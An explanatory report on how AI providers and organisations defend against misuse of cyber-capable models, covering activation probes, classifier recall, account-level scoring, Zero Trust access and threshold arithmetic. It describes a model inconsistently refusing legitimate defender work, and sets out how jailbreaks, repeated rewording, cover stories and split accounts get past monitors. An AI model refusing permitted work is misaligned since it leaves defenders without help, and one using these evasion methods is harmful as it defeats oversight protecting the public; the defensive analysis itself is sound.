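# Layered defences against the misuse of cyber-capable AI models: attack scoring and Zero Trust access

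## What cyber-capable models change and where defences against them stand

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software, write attacks that exploit them, or carry out parts of a break-in with little human help. Two kinds of defence have developed against the misuse of such models. Attack scoring uses a machine-learning system to rate how closely a request resembles an attack. Zero Trust access rules deny access to every user, device or program until it passes a check. AI companies use both defences to decide who may do what with a model, and other organisations use them to protect systems that a model might attack.

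### Vulnerabilities, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit, because many bugs are out of outsiders' reach or do too little damage alone to matter. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and so have had no days to fix.

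Serious exploits usually chain several small flaws together. For example, a program that keeps using memory it has already released may let an attacker read and write memory at will, then redirect what the program does next and take over the machine. Cloudflare, whose network handles roughly a fifth of web traffic, gives this example in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes testing Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of Cloudflare's own code repositories. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before combining them, while Mythos Preview built the chains. It also wrote code to trigger each suspected flaw, ran it, read the failure and tried again until it had a proof.

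Cloudflare got these results by running the model in a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits. Cloudflare's harness ran around fifty bug-hunting agents at a time and used a separate agent to try to disprove their findings. From here on, "harness" refers only to this kind of software, though people sometimes use the word for a whole arrangement of safeguards.

An intrusion is the whole break-in, which happens in stages. The attacker maps the target (reconnaissance), gets a foothold (initial access), moves from that machine to others (lateral movement), secures a way back in (persistence) and copies the data out (exfiltration). According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), AI increases the speed and scale of attacks without changing this sequence, above all in finding flaws, chaining them and proving that the chain works, which used to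 be the slow part of preparing an attack.

Defenders' work has not shrunk as much. Some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's disclosure, but if checking that the fix breaks nothing else takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the check. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few of them fixed the original bug but silently broke something that other code depended on. These problems explain the interest in defences that work while the flaw is still there.

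### What the models can do now

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical". For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
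- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and execute a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

"Hardened" means that the owner has configured the system to resist attack. In that August post, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the company's first designation at this level, and OpenAI released it that week as GPT-6 Astra.

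GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. But known flaws leave traces on the internet, so the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had the same concern and built a second version from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. It still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days and used them in a chain. The 39.0% is probably a better guide than the perfect score to how the model does on unfamiliar flaws.

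OpenAI put more weight on assessments led by human experts. In one, Astra built an exploit chain that started when a hardened browser opened a web page, escaped the sandbox (the isolated process where browsers run untrusted pages) and executed commands on the computer. In another, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Outside testers also saw a large jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports on 226 challenges using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. The evidence that Astra meets the first of OpenAI's two conditions, which refers to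 "many" hardened systems, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own assessments.

There is now better independent evidence for the second condition. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The results are limited because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more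 initial access to internal systems than the designers intended.

Critical is the highest rating, and more models now have it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. In September, only OpenAI's flagship had reached that level, but by late November it was available in Sol, a cheaper model. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security research that OpenAI introduced on 5 November, is also rated Critical. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives its score on ExploitGym, a harder exploit-writing benchmark, as 48.5%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute has not yet tested other companies' newest models on Zero Energy, so how they compare there is unknown.

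Most victims are not currently facing any of this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers used widely available hacking frameworks with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or model access bought from illegal resellers.

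### Why not simply ban the subject

Hacking work is dual use, meaning that the same task serves defenders and attackers, so a model trained to refuse all of it would also turn away defenders. A maintainer who wants to know whether a bug matters asks the model to find the flaw and show that it can be exploited, which is exactly what an attacker would ask. Defenders cannot easily do without the working exploit, because models asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare found that speculative reports vastly outnumber solid ones. A team can act on a report that includes a working exploit. The maintainer and the attacker differ in who they are and whose system they are testing, and the text of the request is poor evidence of either.

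A ban would also hurt defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previews a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, with the Linux kernel project alone patching more than a thousand in a single month. Refusals by one company's models would put that work at risk without affecting open models.

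Relying on the model itself to refuse requests does not work well either. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models but still refused some requests. In one case it declined to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed once something irrelevant in the project's setup had changed, although the code was identical. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals are real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary.

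### A score and an access rule

What is left is to sort requests and people, and each of the two instruments does one half of that.

An attack score is a number that a machine-learning model gives a request, a prompt or a whole account, based on how closely it resembles an attack. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks the request, sends it elsewhere or passes it to a human. The system can treat a legitimate request as an attack (a false positive) or let a real attack through (a missed attack). A stricter threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false positives.

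When attacks are rare, even a good scoring model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its model catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It stops 95 attacks and misses five, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

Scoring may still catch attacks run by these models. Cloudflare observes that a model working against a hardened target often makes more noise than a careful human would, because it has to probe and adapt. In Irregular's tests, Astra improved on its predecessor in almost everything except evasion, where its success rate was 52%, compared with 51%. The evasion result is weak evidence because it comes from one part of a suite of only 22 short challenges.

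An access rule checks which person or program is making a request, what device they are using, and whether the policy allows them that particular thing. This can make a very large difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%.

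Zero Trust is the best-known family of access rules. It is a reaction against the older design in which a company defended the boundary of its network and trusted whatever was inside. Practitioners usually summarise it as three principles.

1. Check every access explicitly. Each request has to show an identity and satisfy a policy, even if it comes from the next desk.
2. Grant the least privilege needed. A payroll clerk's account opens the payroll system and nothing else, and so does an AI agent working on the clerk's behalf.
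3. Assume a breach has happened. Designers plan as though an intruder is already inside, and ask how far that intruder could get.

Cloudflare's internal testers apply the third principle. They assume the outer defences have failed, then look for any single identity, path or credential that gives more access than it should.

Attack scoring and access rules fail in different ways, which is the main argument for using both. A thief with a stolen but valid login can satisfy an access rule, but may still behave unusually enough for the scoring to flag them. Access rules may also block an attack that scores as harmless because it is unlike anything in the training data. Each defence can also inform the other. For example, OpenAI has its models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it judges to be higher risk.

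### Around the model and around its targets

The pair stands in two places, and it is easy to mix them up.

The first is around the model, where the company that runs it can see the prompt, the answer and the account's history, and can step in before an exploit exists. OpenAI layers trained refusals, classifiers (models that sort permitted from harmful use) and later detection of abusive accounts. It also runs trusted access, a programme that loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. The reasoning is similar to Zero Trust, in that having an account does not entitle anyone to the dangerous capabilities. However, model providers do not usually use that term, and the fit is loose because members of the public get the restricted model without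 that kind of vetting.

The second place for defences is around the systems that a model could attack. An organisation there sees only what arrives at its website or login page, never the attacker's prompt. But it does not matter which model sent the traffic, even if it was one of the open models or came through one of the resold accounts that the NCSC warns about, over which the original provider has little or no control. In June 2026 Cloudflare described a design for this second place that pairs machine-learned attack scores on each incoming web request with Zero Trust checks on every internal application. Cloudflare sells nearly all the products in that design and gave no error rates for the scores, so its post is good evidence of how the parts fit together but weaker evidence of how well they work.

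In the Zero Energy test, the AI Security Institute switched off all the safeguards around the models, leaving only a well-designed network with automated controls and nobody on duty. Because of the configuration mistake, the models in effect began as intruders who already had a foothold. Under the third principle, designers should plan for this situation. Both Astra models got through in every run they completed.

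## How model providers score requests and accounts for cyber misuse

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and this training is the first defence against misuse. It works well with ordinary users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 in a cyber safety evaluation using examples from real user traffic, according to OpenAI's system card for the model, the safety document that accompanies a release. The training is less effective against attackers, as OpenAI found with a fixed set of cyber prompts that other AI models had written to get past the training of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

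Refusals are also inconsistent. Cloudflare's testers saw Mythos Preview refuse some vulnerability research, then agree to it after an irrelevant change. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs in one codebase but refused to write a demonstration exploit, then gave a different answer when the testers reframed the request. Even an identical request could succeed on one run and fail on the next. Cloudflare gives examples but no counts, so it is hard to know how common this is. The testers were doing legitimate work on their own code, so refusing them was a mistake, but an attacker would benefit from the same inconsistency.

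A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9⁷), and asking twenty times raises the chance to 88%. Real tries are not fully independent, but an attacker can reword the request between them, which probably helps more than plain repetition. The model can do little about this alone because it usually has access to only one conversation, with no record of having refused the same person earlier.

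Providers therefore add systems outside the model that score its inputs and outputs. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practices, groups this monitoring with access control as a measure developers take when they deploy a model rather than when they train it.

### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

A user with no special approval might ask GPT-6 Astra to find flaws in a web browser and chain them into a working attack, and the model might start to answer instead of refusing.

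While it does, activation classifiers monitor its internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. An activation classifier, or probe, takes some of these numbers as its input. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

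s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Engineers run the model on exchanges that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until the two groups get clearly different scores. OpenAI's probes may be more elaborate. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. However, the weights only work for one model, because another model represents the same idea with different numbers. OpenAI therefore has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model.

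If the activations suggest that harmful output is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check tests whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore just pauses the answer, so OpenAI can use a more sensitive probe than it could if every alarm ended the conversation. OpenAI uses this arrangement for higher-risk uses, and sends worrying conversations on to a slower, more thorough model called the safety reasoner.

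Another route to the safety reasoner covers all conversations. Fast topical classifiers first determine whether a message concerns cybersecurity (or biology and chemistry, the other area where OpenAI applies these safeguards). They sort only by subject, so a student asking how memory bugs work and a criminal asking for an exploit should both count as cyber. Some of the classifiers use activations, while others are updated versions of those OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A message flagged by any of them goes to the safety reasoner.

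The safety reasoner, a model OpenAI trained for this job, works out where the response belongs in a taxonomy of threats, if anywhere, and blocks it if that category counts as high risk. It blocks, for example, "scaled agentic vulnerability research", in which AI agents search for flaws in bulk, and the development of chained exploits. Both restrictions apply to users outside the trusted access programme, so the user in this example should get no answer. An approved defender might get one, but OpenAI still monitors approved users, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain off limits to them.

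OpenAI uses a fast topical classifier to select messages for a slower safety reasoner, because reasoning is expensive. In a made-up example where 2% of a million messages touch on hacking, the safety reasoner processes 20,000 messages instead of a million. But each stage can miss attacks. If, in the same example, the topical classifier passes on 95% of dangerous messages and the safety reasoner recognises 85% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. Putting one filter in front of another saves money and prevents some harmless requests from being flagged, but it can only reduce the share of attacks caught. Running several topical classifiers side by side, where any one of them can flag a message, catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

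Not every OpenAI model has all of these safeguards. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-5.6 Luna had only the older topical classifier. When GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out in September, OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Astra also has a monitor for actions the model takes without the user's authorisation, which is a different problem from misuse by the user.

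### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI measures its misuse monitor by recall, which is the share of truly high-risk cases that the monitor flags. It reports that Astra's safety reasoner performs about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. It made the same comparison for GPT-5.6, which has the same combination of topical classifier and safety reasoner, and for that model OpenAI gives these figures for the whole system:

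| Recall, GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80.6% | 94.8% |
| On prompts | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| On the model's output | 79.8% | 89.7% |

The monitor missed about one in five high-risk cyber cases, compared with about one in twenty in biology. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. The monitor may well do better on blatant attacks, but a test set can only contain kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. Recall also doesn't measure false positives, so a monitor that flagged every message would score 100%.

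The breakdown is more worrying than the overall figure because the prompt check seems to miss nearly all the cyber cases that the output check misses. "Overall" presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the output. The prompt check missed 25.1% of cyber cases and the output check missed 20.2%, so if they failed independently, both would miss only about 5%. Together they missed 19.4%. Adding the prompt check to the output check improved detection by less than one percentage point, compared with about five points in biology. The misses may overlap because a cover story that makes a request look innocent also makes the answer look innocent.

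Several layers of defence protect little better than one if they all miss the same misuse. In biology, OpenAI tries to avoid this by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 system card that a single miss need not be serious, because a model gives meaningful help with hacking only over dozens to hundreds of turns, as it tries things, reads the results and tries again. An attacker who had to defeat the safeguards afresh on every turn would soon get stuck. For an attack that takes ten risky exchanges, each with a 19.4% chance of escaping the monitor, all ten would escape about once in 13 million attempts if the chances were independent.

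The ten checks are not independent. An attacker who finds a disguise that works will use it again on the next turn, and if it works every time, the chance of escaping all ten checks is nearly the same as the chance of escaping one. OpenAI accepts this, so it worries much more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many tasks, than about tricks that work once. The argument is sound as long as universal jailbreaks are hard to find, which only testing can establish.

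### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic depends even more heavily on its classifiers, because they separate two of its products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is open to everyone, while only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers can use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anyone who could reliably get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

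The safeguards on Fable 5 have two stages, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication. A probe screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and then a separate classifier assesses the exchange. Anthropic trained its classifiers on exchanges that broke its cyber rules and on attacks from automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that act as attackers. OpenAI's design is quite similar, in that both companies use signals from inside the model that take little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges, then use a separate system for closer analysis.

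Providers differ in what they do after flagging a request. When Fable 5's safeguards flag one, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-most-capable model at the time, often answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all of the model's safeguards, including those for biology, so the rate for cyber alone must be lower. The rate for people who work in security is surely much higher.

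OpenAI did something similar earlier in 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability, one level below Critical. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's help page for programmers, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI said its checks applied to whole accounts at that stage, and it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Astra's misuse monitor blocks the response.

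Rerouting reduces the harm from false positives, because a programmer whose harmless question trips the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. It hinders attackers only to the extent that the fallback model is less useful to them than the original. Opus 4.8 is a strong model, and a rerouted attacker can keep using it, subject to whatever safeguards it has. As fallback models improve, providers will find it harder to show that sending attackers to them is safe. Rerouting can also tip off an attacker. GPT-5.3-Codex users could see in their logs which model had answered, which is fair to honest customers but also helps attackers learn which wordings trigger the classifier.

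### Four categories of cyber use

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 to all users, it published a fairly detailed definition of what a classifier should catch. The definition sorts cyber work into four categories, each with its own intended treatment.

| Category | What the classifiers should do | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all of it | Making ransomware; getting past antivirus software |
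| High-risk dual use | Block it until there are better controls on who has access | Developing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to others |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find |
| Benign use | Allow it | Fixing a known flaw; taking malware apart to see how it works |

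Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass.

Anthropic says that all security skills are dual use to some degree, including the ones it prohibits. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network to test whether their own alarms work. Anthropic prohibits these activities anyway because it judges that they can do great harm, often appear in real attacks and help attackers far more than defenders.

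In the high-risk dual-use category, whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what authorisation they have, which the text alone cannot establish. A user can claim to have permission, but a classifier cannot verify this. Blocking these requests for everyone is a crude solution, and Anthropic presents it as temporary.

Anthropic's limit on vulnerability research is more unusual because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding "high-uplift" vulnerabilities, which it defines as those that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many models can already find a flaw, attackers can too, so it is better for Fable 5 to find it and help fix it. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks the model from generating them automatically, even for known flaws, because attackers can sometimes build one from a public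 bug report or a security patch.

This seems like the right principle, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. The classifier can't directly observe whether some other model could find a particular flaw, so it has to estimate this from signs such as how complex the bug looks. The right answer also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the classifier needs regular updates to keep applying the same rule.

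OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 instead allowed people to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, but prohibited long-running research by agents and chained attacks on other people's live systems. This distinction depends on how much work the model does and how much of it the model does on its own, both of which are easier to observe than whether a rival model could have done the same. The approach is weak against a patient user who keeps each request small.

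Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, or tools for solving CAPTCHAs. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited use, for example, but a different system handles one that only tricks somebody into sending money. Separate classifiers block some of this activity, and Anthropic does not consider all of it harmful.

Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos in its later models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards that prevent Fable from doing certain tasks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is still the restricted counterpart of a Mythos model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity safeguards as strong, and says that organisations that want the Mythos version for security work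 can apply through a verification programme.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude itself as a scorer. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a score for how urgently a human should look at the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

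Having a top model read every conversation a second time would normally take a lot of compute. Self-assessment avoids most of this because the model has just processed the conversation, and its intermediate results are still in memory (the KV cache). The model only has to read one short instruction and write a few words. The assessments should also improve with each generation of models, since the model that has the conversation also judges it.

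On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of those it considered high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an AI model, working from written instructions, so these percentages measure agreement between two models and don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Because attacks are rare, a 1% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for a system that blocked users immediately. It matters less here because self-assessment is used to rank conversations for review. The assessment runs after the reply, so it cannot stop the reply it assesses.

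Self-assessment may fail for the same reason as the original response. If a cover story persuaded Claude to help, the story is still in the conversation when Claude judges whether it should have helped. The agreement figures do not show how often this happens. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and helped the company improve its other classifiers. This suggests that self-assessment has at least partly different weaknesses from the other methods, as an extra layer should. The prompt and output checks on GPT-5.6 apparently lacked this difference.

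### From messages to accounts

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign run through Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, suspected state-sponsored attackers used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, and Claude carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting similar AI-driven campaigns by criminal groups and hacktivists.

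A campaign like this consists of a very large number of small jobs, such as listing the services that a company exposes to the internet, explaining a configuration file or summarising the contents of a database. A classifier cannot recognise the campaign from a single request, because a system administrator might ask for any of these on an ordinary day. The evidence of an attack is in the combination of requests, and above all in one user making them against thirty unrelated organisations. A system that scores each message separately and keeps no record of it would miss that evidence.

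OpenAI's threat model for Astra accounts for users who combine individually permissible steps into something harmful, spreading them over several sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI therefore assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns. The outcomes it most wants to prevent are a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

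Scoring by account also helps with false alarms. At the rates in the earlier example (one attacker in 10,000, and a classifier that flags 95% of attacks and 1% of everything else), a single flag means about a 1% chance that the account belongs to an attacker. If the flags are independent, a second raises the chance to 47% and a third to 99%. Weaker signals add up in the same way, but more slowly, so a provider can learn from steps that would never justify a block by themselves.

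For some people, the flags are not independent. A security researcher who triggers the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, because their job involves work that resembles an attack. Three flags on such an account are therefore little more evidence of misuse than one. The calculation distinguishes attackers well from the general public but poorly from defenders, which is a large part of why both companies also give defenders a way to prove who they are.

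OpenAI says that it uses a variety of signals about an account's behaviour. It mentions repeated attempts to chain exploits, vulnerability research on a large scale, signs of malicious intent, and a pattern of escalation towards something harmful. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human. After that, depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may take one or more of these steps, roughly from mildest to harshest:

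- monitor the account more closely
- move it to a setting that blocks more
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access
- take away the most advanced cyber capabilities
- suspend or ban the account

An honest researcher whose requests are flagged can verify their identity when prompted, which a criminal will usually not want to do. The prompt therefore helps separate honest users from criminals, and it burdens honest users much less than a ban would.

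OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary. Under the stricter setting, used for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. OpenAI's monitoring systems also take in more context for these accounts, to catch abuse spread over more than one conversation. This is a sensible defence against an attacker who keeps retrying. With a fixed refusal rate, every extra try raises the chance that at least one works, but if failed tries push the account into a stricter setting, each one makes the next less likely to succeed.

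One account often represents many people, which makes scoring by account less reliable. Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, which send all their users' traffic through one business account on the API (the interface that programs use to reach the model). If one user of a popular coding app tries to write malware, OpenAI sees a flag on the app's account, and restricting that account would also restrict the app's other users. OpenAI therefore lets these companies attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that it can tell end users apart and act against one of them. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI depends on the company to fill it in honestly. An app developer has good reason to do so, but an illegal reseller of model access, of the kind that Britain's NCSC has linked to recent attacks, has a strong incentive not to.

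Attackers can also open many accounts and split the work so that each account's share looks harmless, or steal an account with a good history. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Stolen accounts are especially hard for this kind of scoring to catch, because the history that makes them look safe comes from the previous user. OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will sometimes affect people doing valuable defensive work.

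### Keeping enough data to see the pattern

Finding a pattern across requests requires keeping some record of them. For example, some API requests reach OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by agents without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each one, but it cannot connect them into a complete sequence, so it cannot automatically pause the conversation they belong to.

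When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it announced that it would require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' services. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the aim is to detect complex attacks, including new jailbreaks and behaviour spread across several requests. Anthropic also expects the data to help it reduce false positives. It said it would not use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety.

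Business customers have good reasons to dislike providers storing their prompts. The prompts can contain unreleased source code, legal papers or patients' records, and some customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. A promise about how a company will use data does not prevent someone from stealing it. Security teams are in the worst position, because their conversations with a model may list unfixed vulnerabilities in their own systems. An archive of these conversations would be very valuable to the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

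Anthropic responded in November 2026 with a product called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the product helps customers with zero-retention agreements spot misuse of Claude spread over many requests, while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. It is in public beta, so customers can use it while Anthropic is still testing it.

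Moving the records to the customer addresses much of the privacy objection. It suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen access key, since the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It is less clear how well this works when the customer is the attacker or a front company for one, because the attacker then controls the machine holding the evidence. A provider offering this arrangement has to be fairly sure who its customer is before the first request arrives.

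## Where the blocking threshold is set and what it costs defenders

A stricter blocking threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users, because a cyber classifier gives some harmless requests the same scores as attacks. To stop more attacks while blocking fewer honest users, a provider needs a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

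As an illustration, suppose people have 10 million conversations about cybersecurity with a model, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A first classifier flags 95% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. A second classifier checks only the flagged conversations, and blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
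| Flagged at the first stage | 950 | about 100,000 |
| Blocked at the second stage | about 900 | about 2,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags from the first stage are correct, compared with nearly 1 in 3 blocks from the second. By the end of the second stage, about 100 attacks have got through.

The provider could make the second stage stricter, so that it catches 99% of the malicious conversations but blocks 10% of the harmless ones. It would then stop about 38 more attacks and block about 8,000 more harmless conversations, or roughly 210 for each extra attack stopped.

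Whether that is a good trade depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The standard rule in decision theory is to block a conversation when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected cost of refusing:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the conversation is malicious, H is the harm an attacker would do with the answer, and C is the harm of refusing an honest user. The expected harm from answering equals the expected harm from refusing when p = C / (C + H). If H is 1,000 times as large as C, the provider should block any conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious, even though this means refusing up to a thousand honest users for each attacker. H should include only the harm that this answer adds. If the attacker could get equally good help from another model, H is close to zero and there is little reason to block.

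The table assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. If the same harmless requests tended to trigger both classifiers, and the second stage wrongly blocked 20% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 2%, it would block 20,000 harmless conversations. These errors would also fall on a small group of people. If all 20,000 conversations, 0.2% of the harmless total, came from 2,000 security researchers, each would lose an average of ten.

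### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets a strict threshold so that its classifiers block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company knew that the wider margin on Fable 5 would frustrate users, but accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. In the launch post, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly.

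The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past the blocking threshold. If the classifier blocks a wide band of harmless requests, that user reaches only harmless material.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led to a temporary suspension of Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration, so the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

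Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first release too restrictive. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, H was close to zero and the stricter filter provided very little direct protection. It may have been more useful for satisfying the US government, which had reacted to the Amazon report and worked with Anthropic on the fix.

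### What the 5% figure leaves out

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, includes sessions where the classifiers were right to intervene, so it isn't a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that are blocked. It also counts a session with one interruption the same as a session with twenty. The figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If security work made up 2% of sessions and all of them fell back to another model, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

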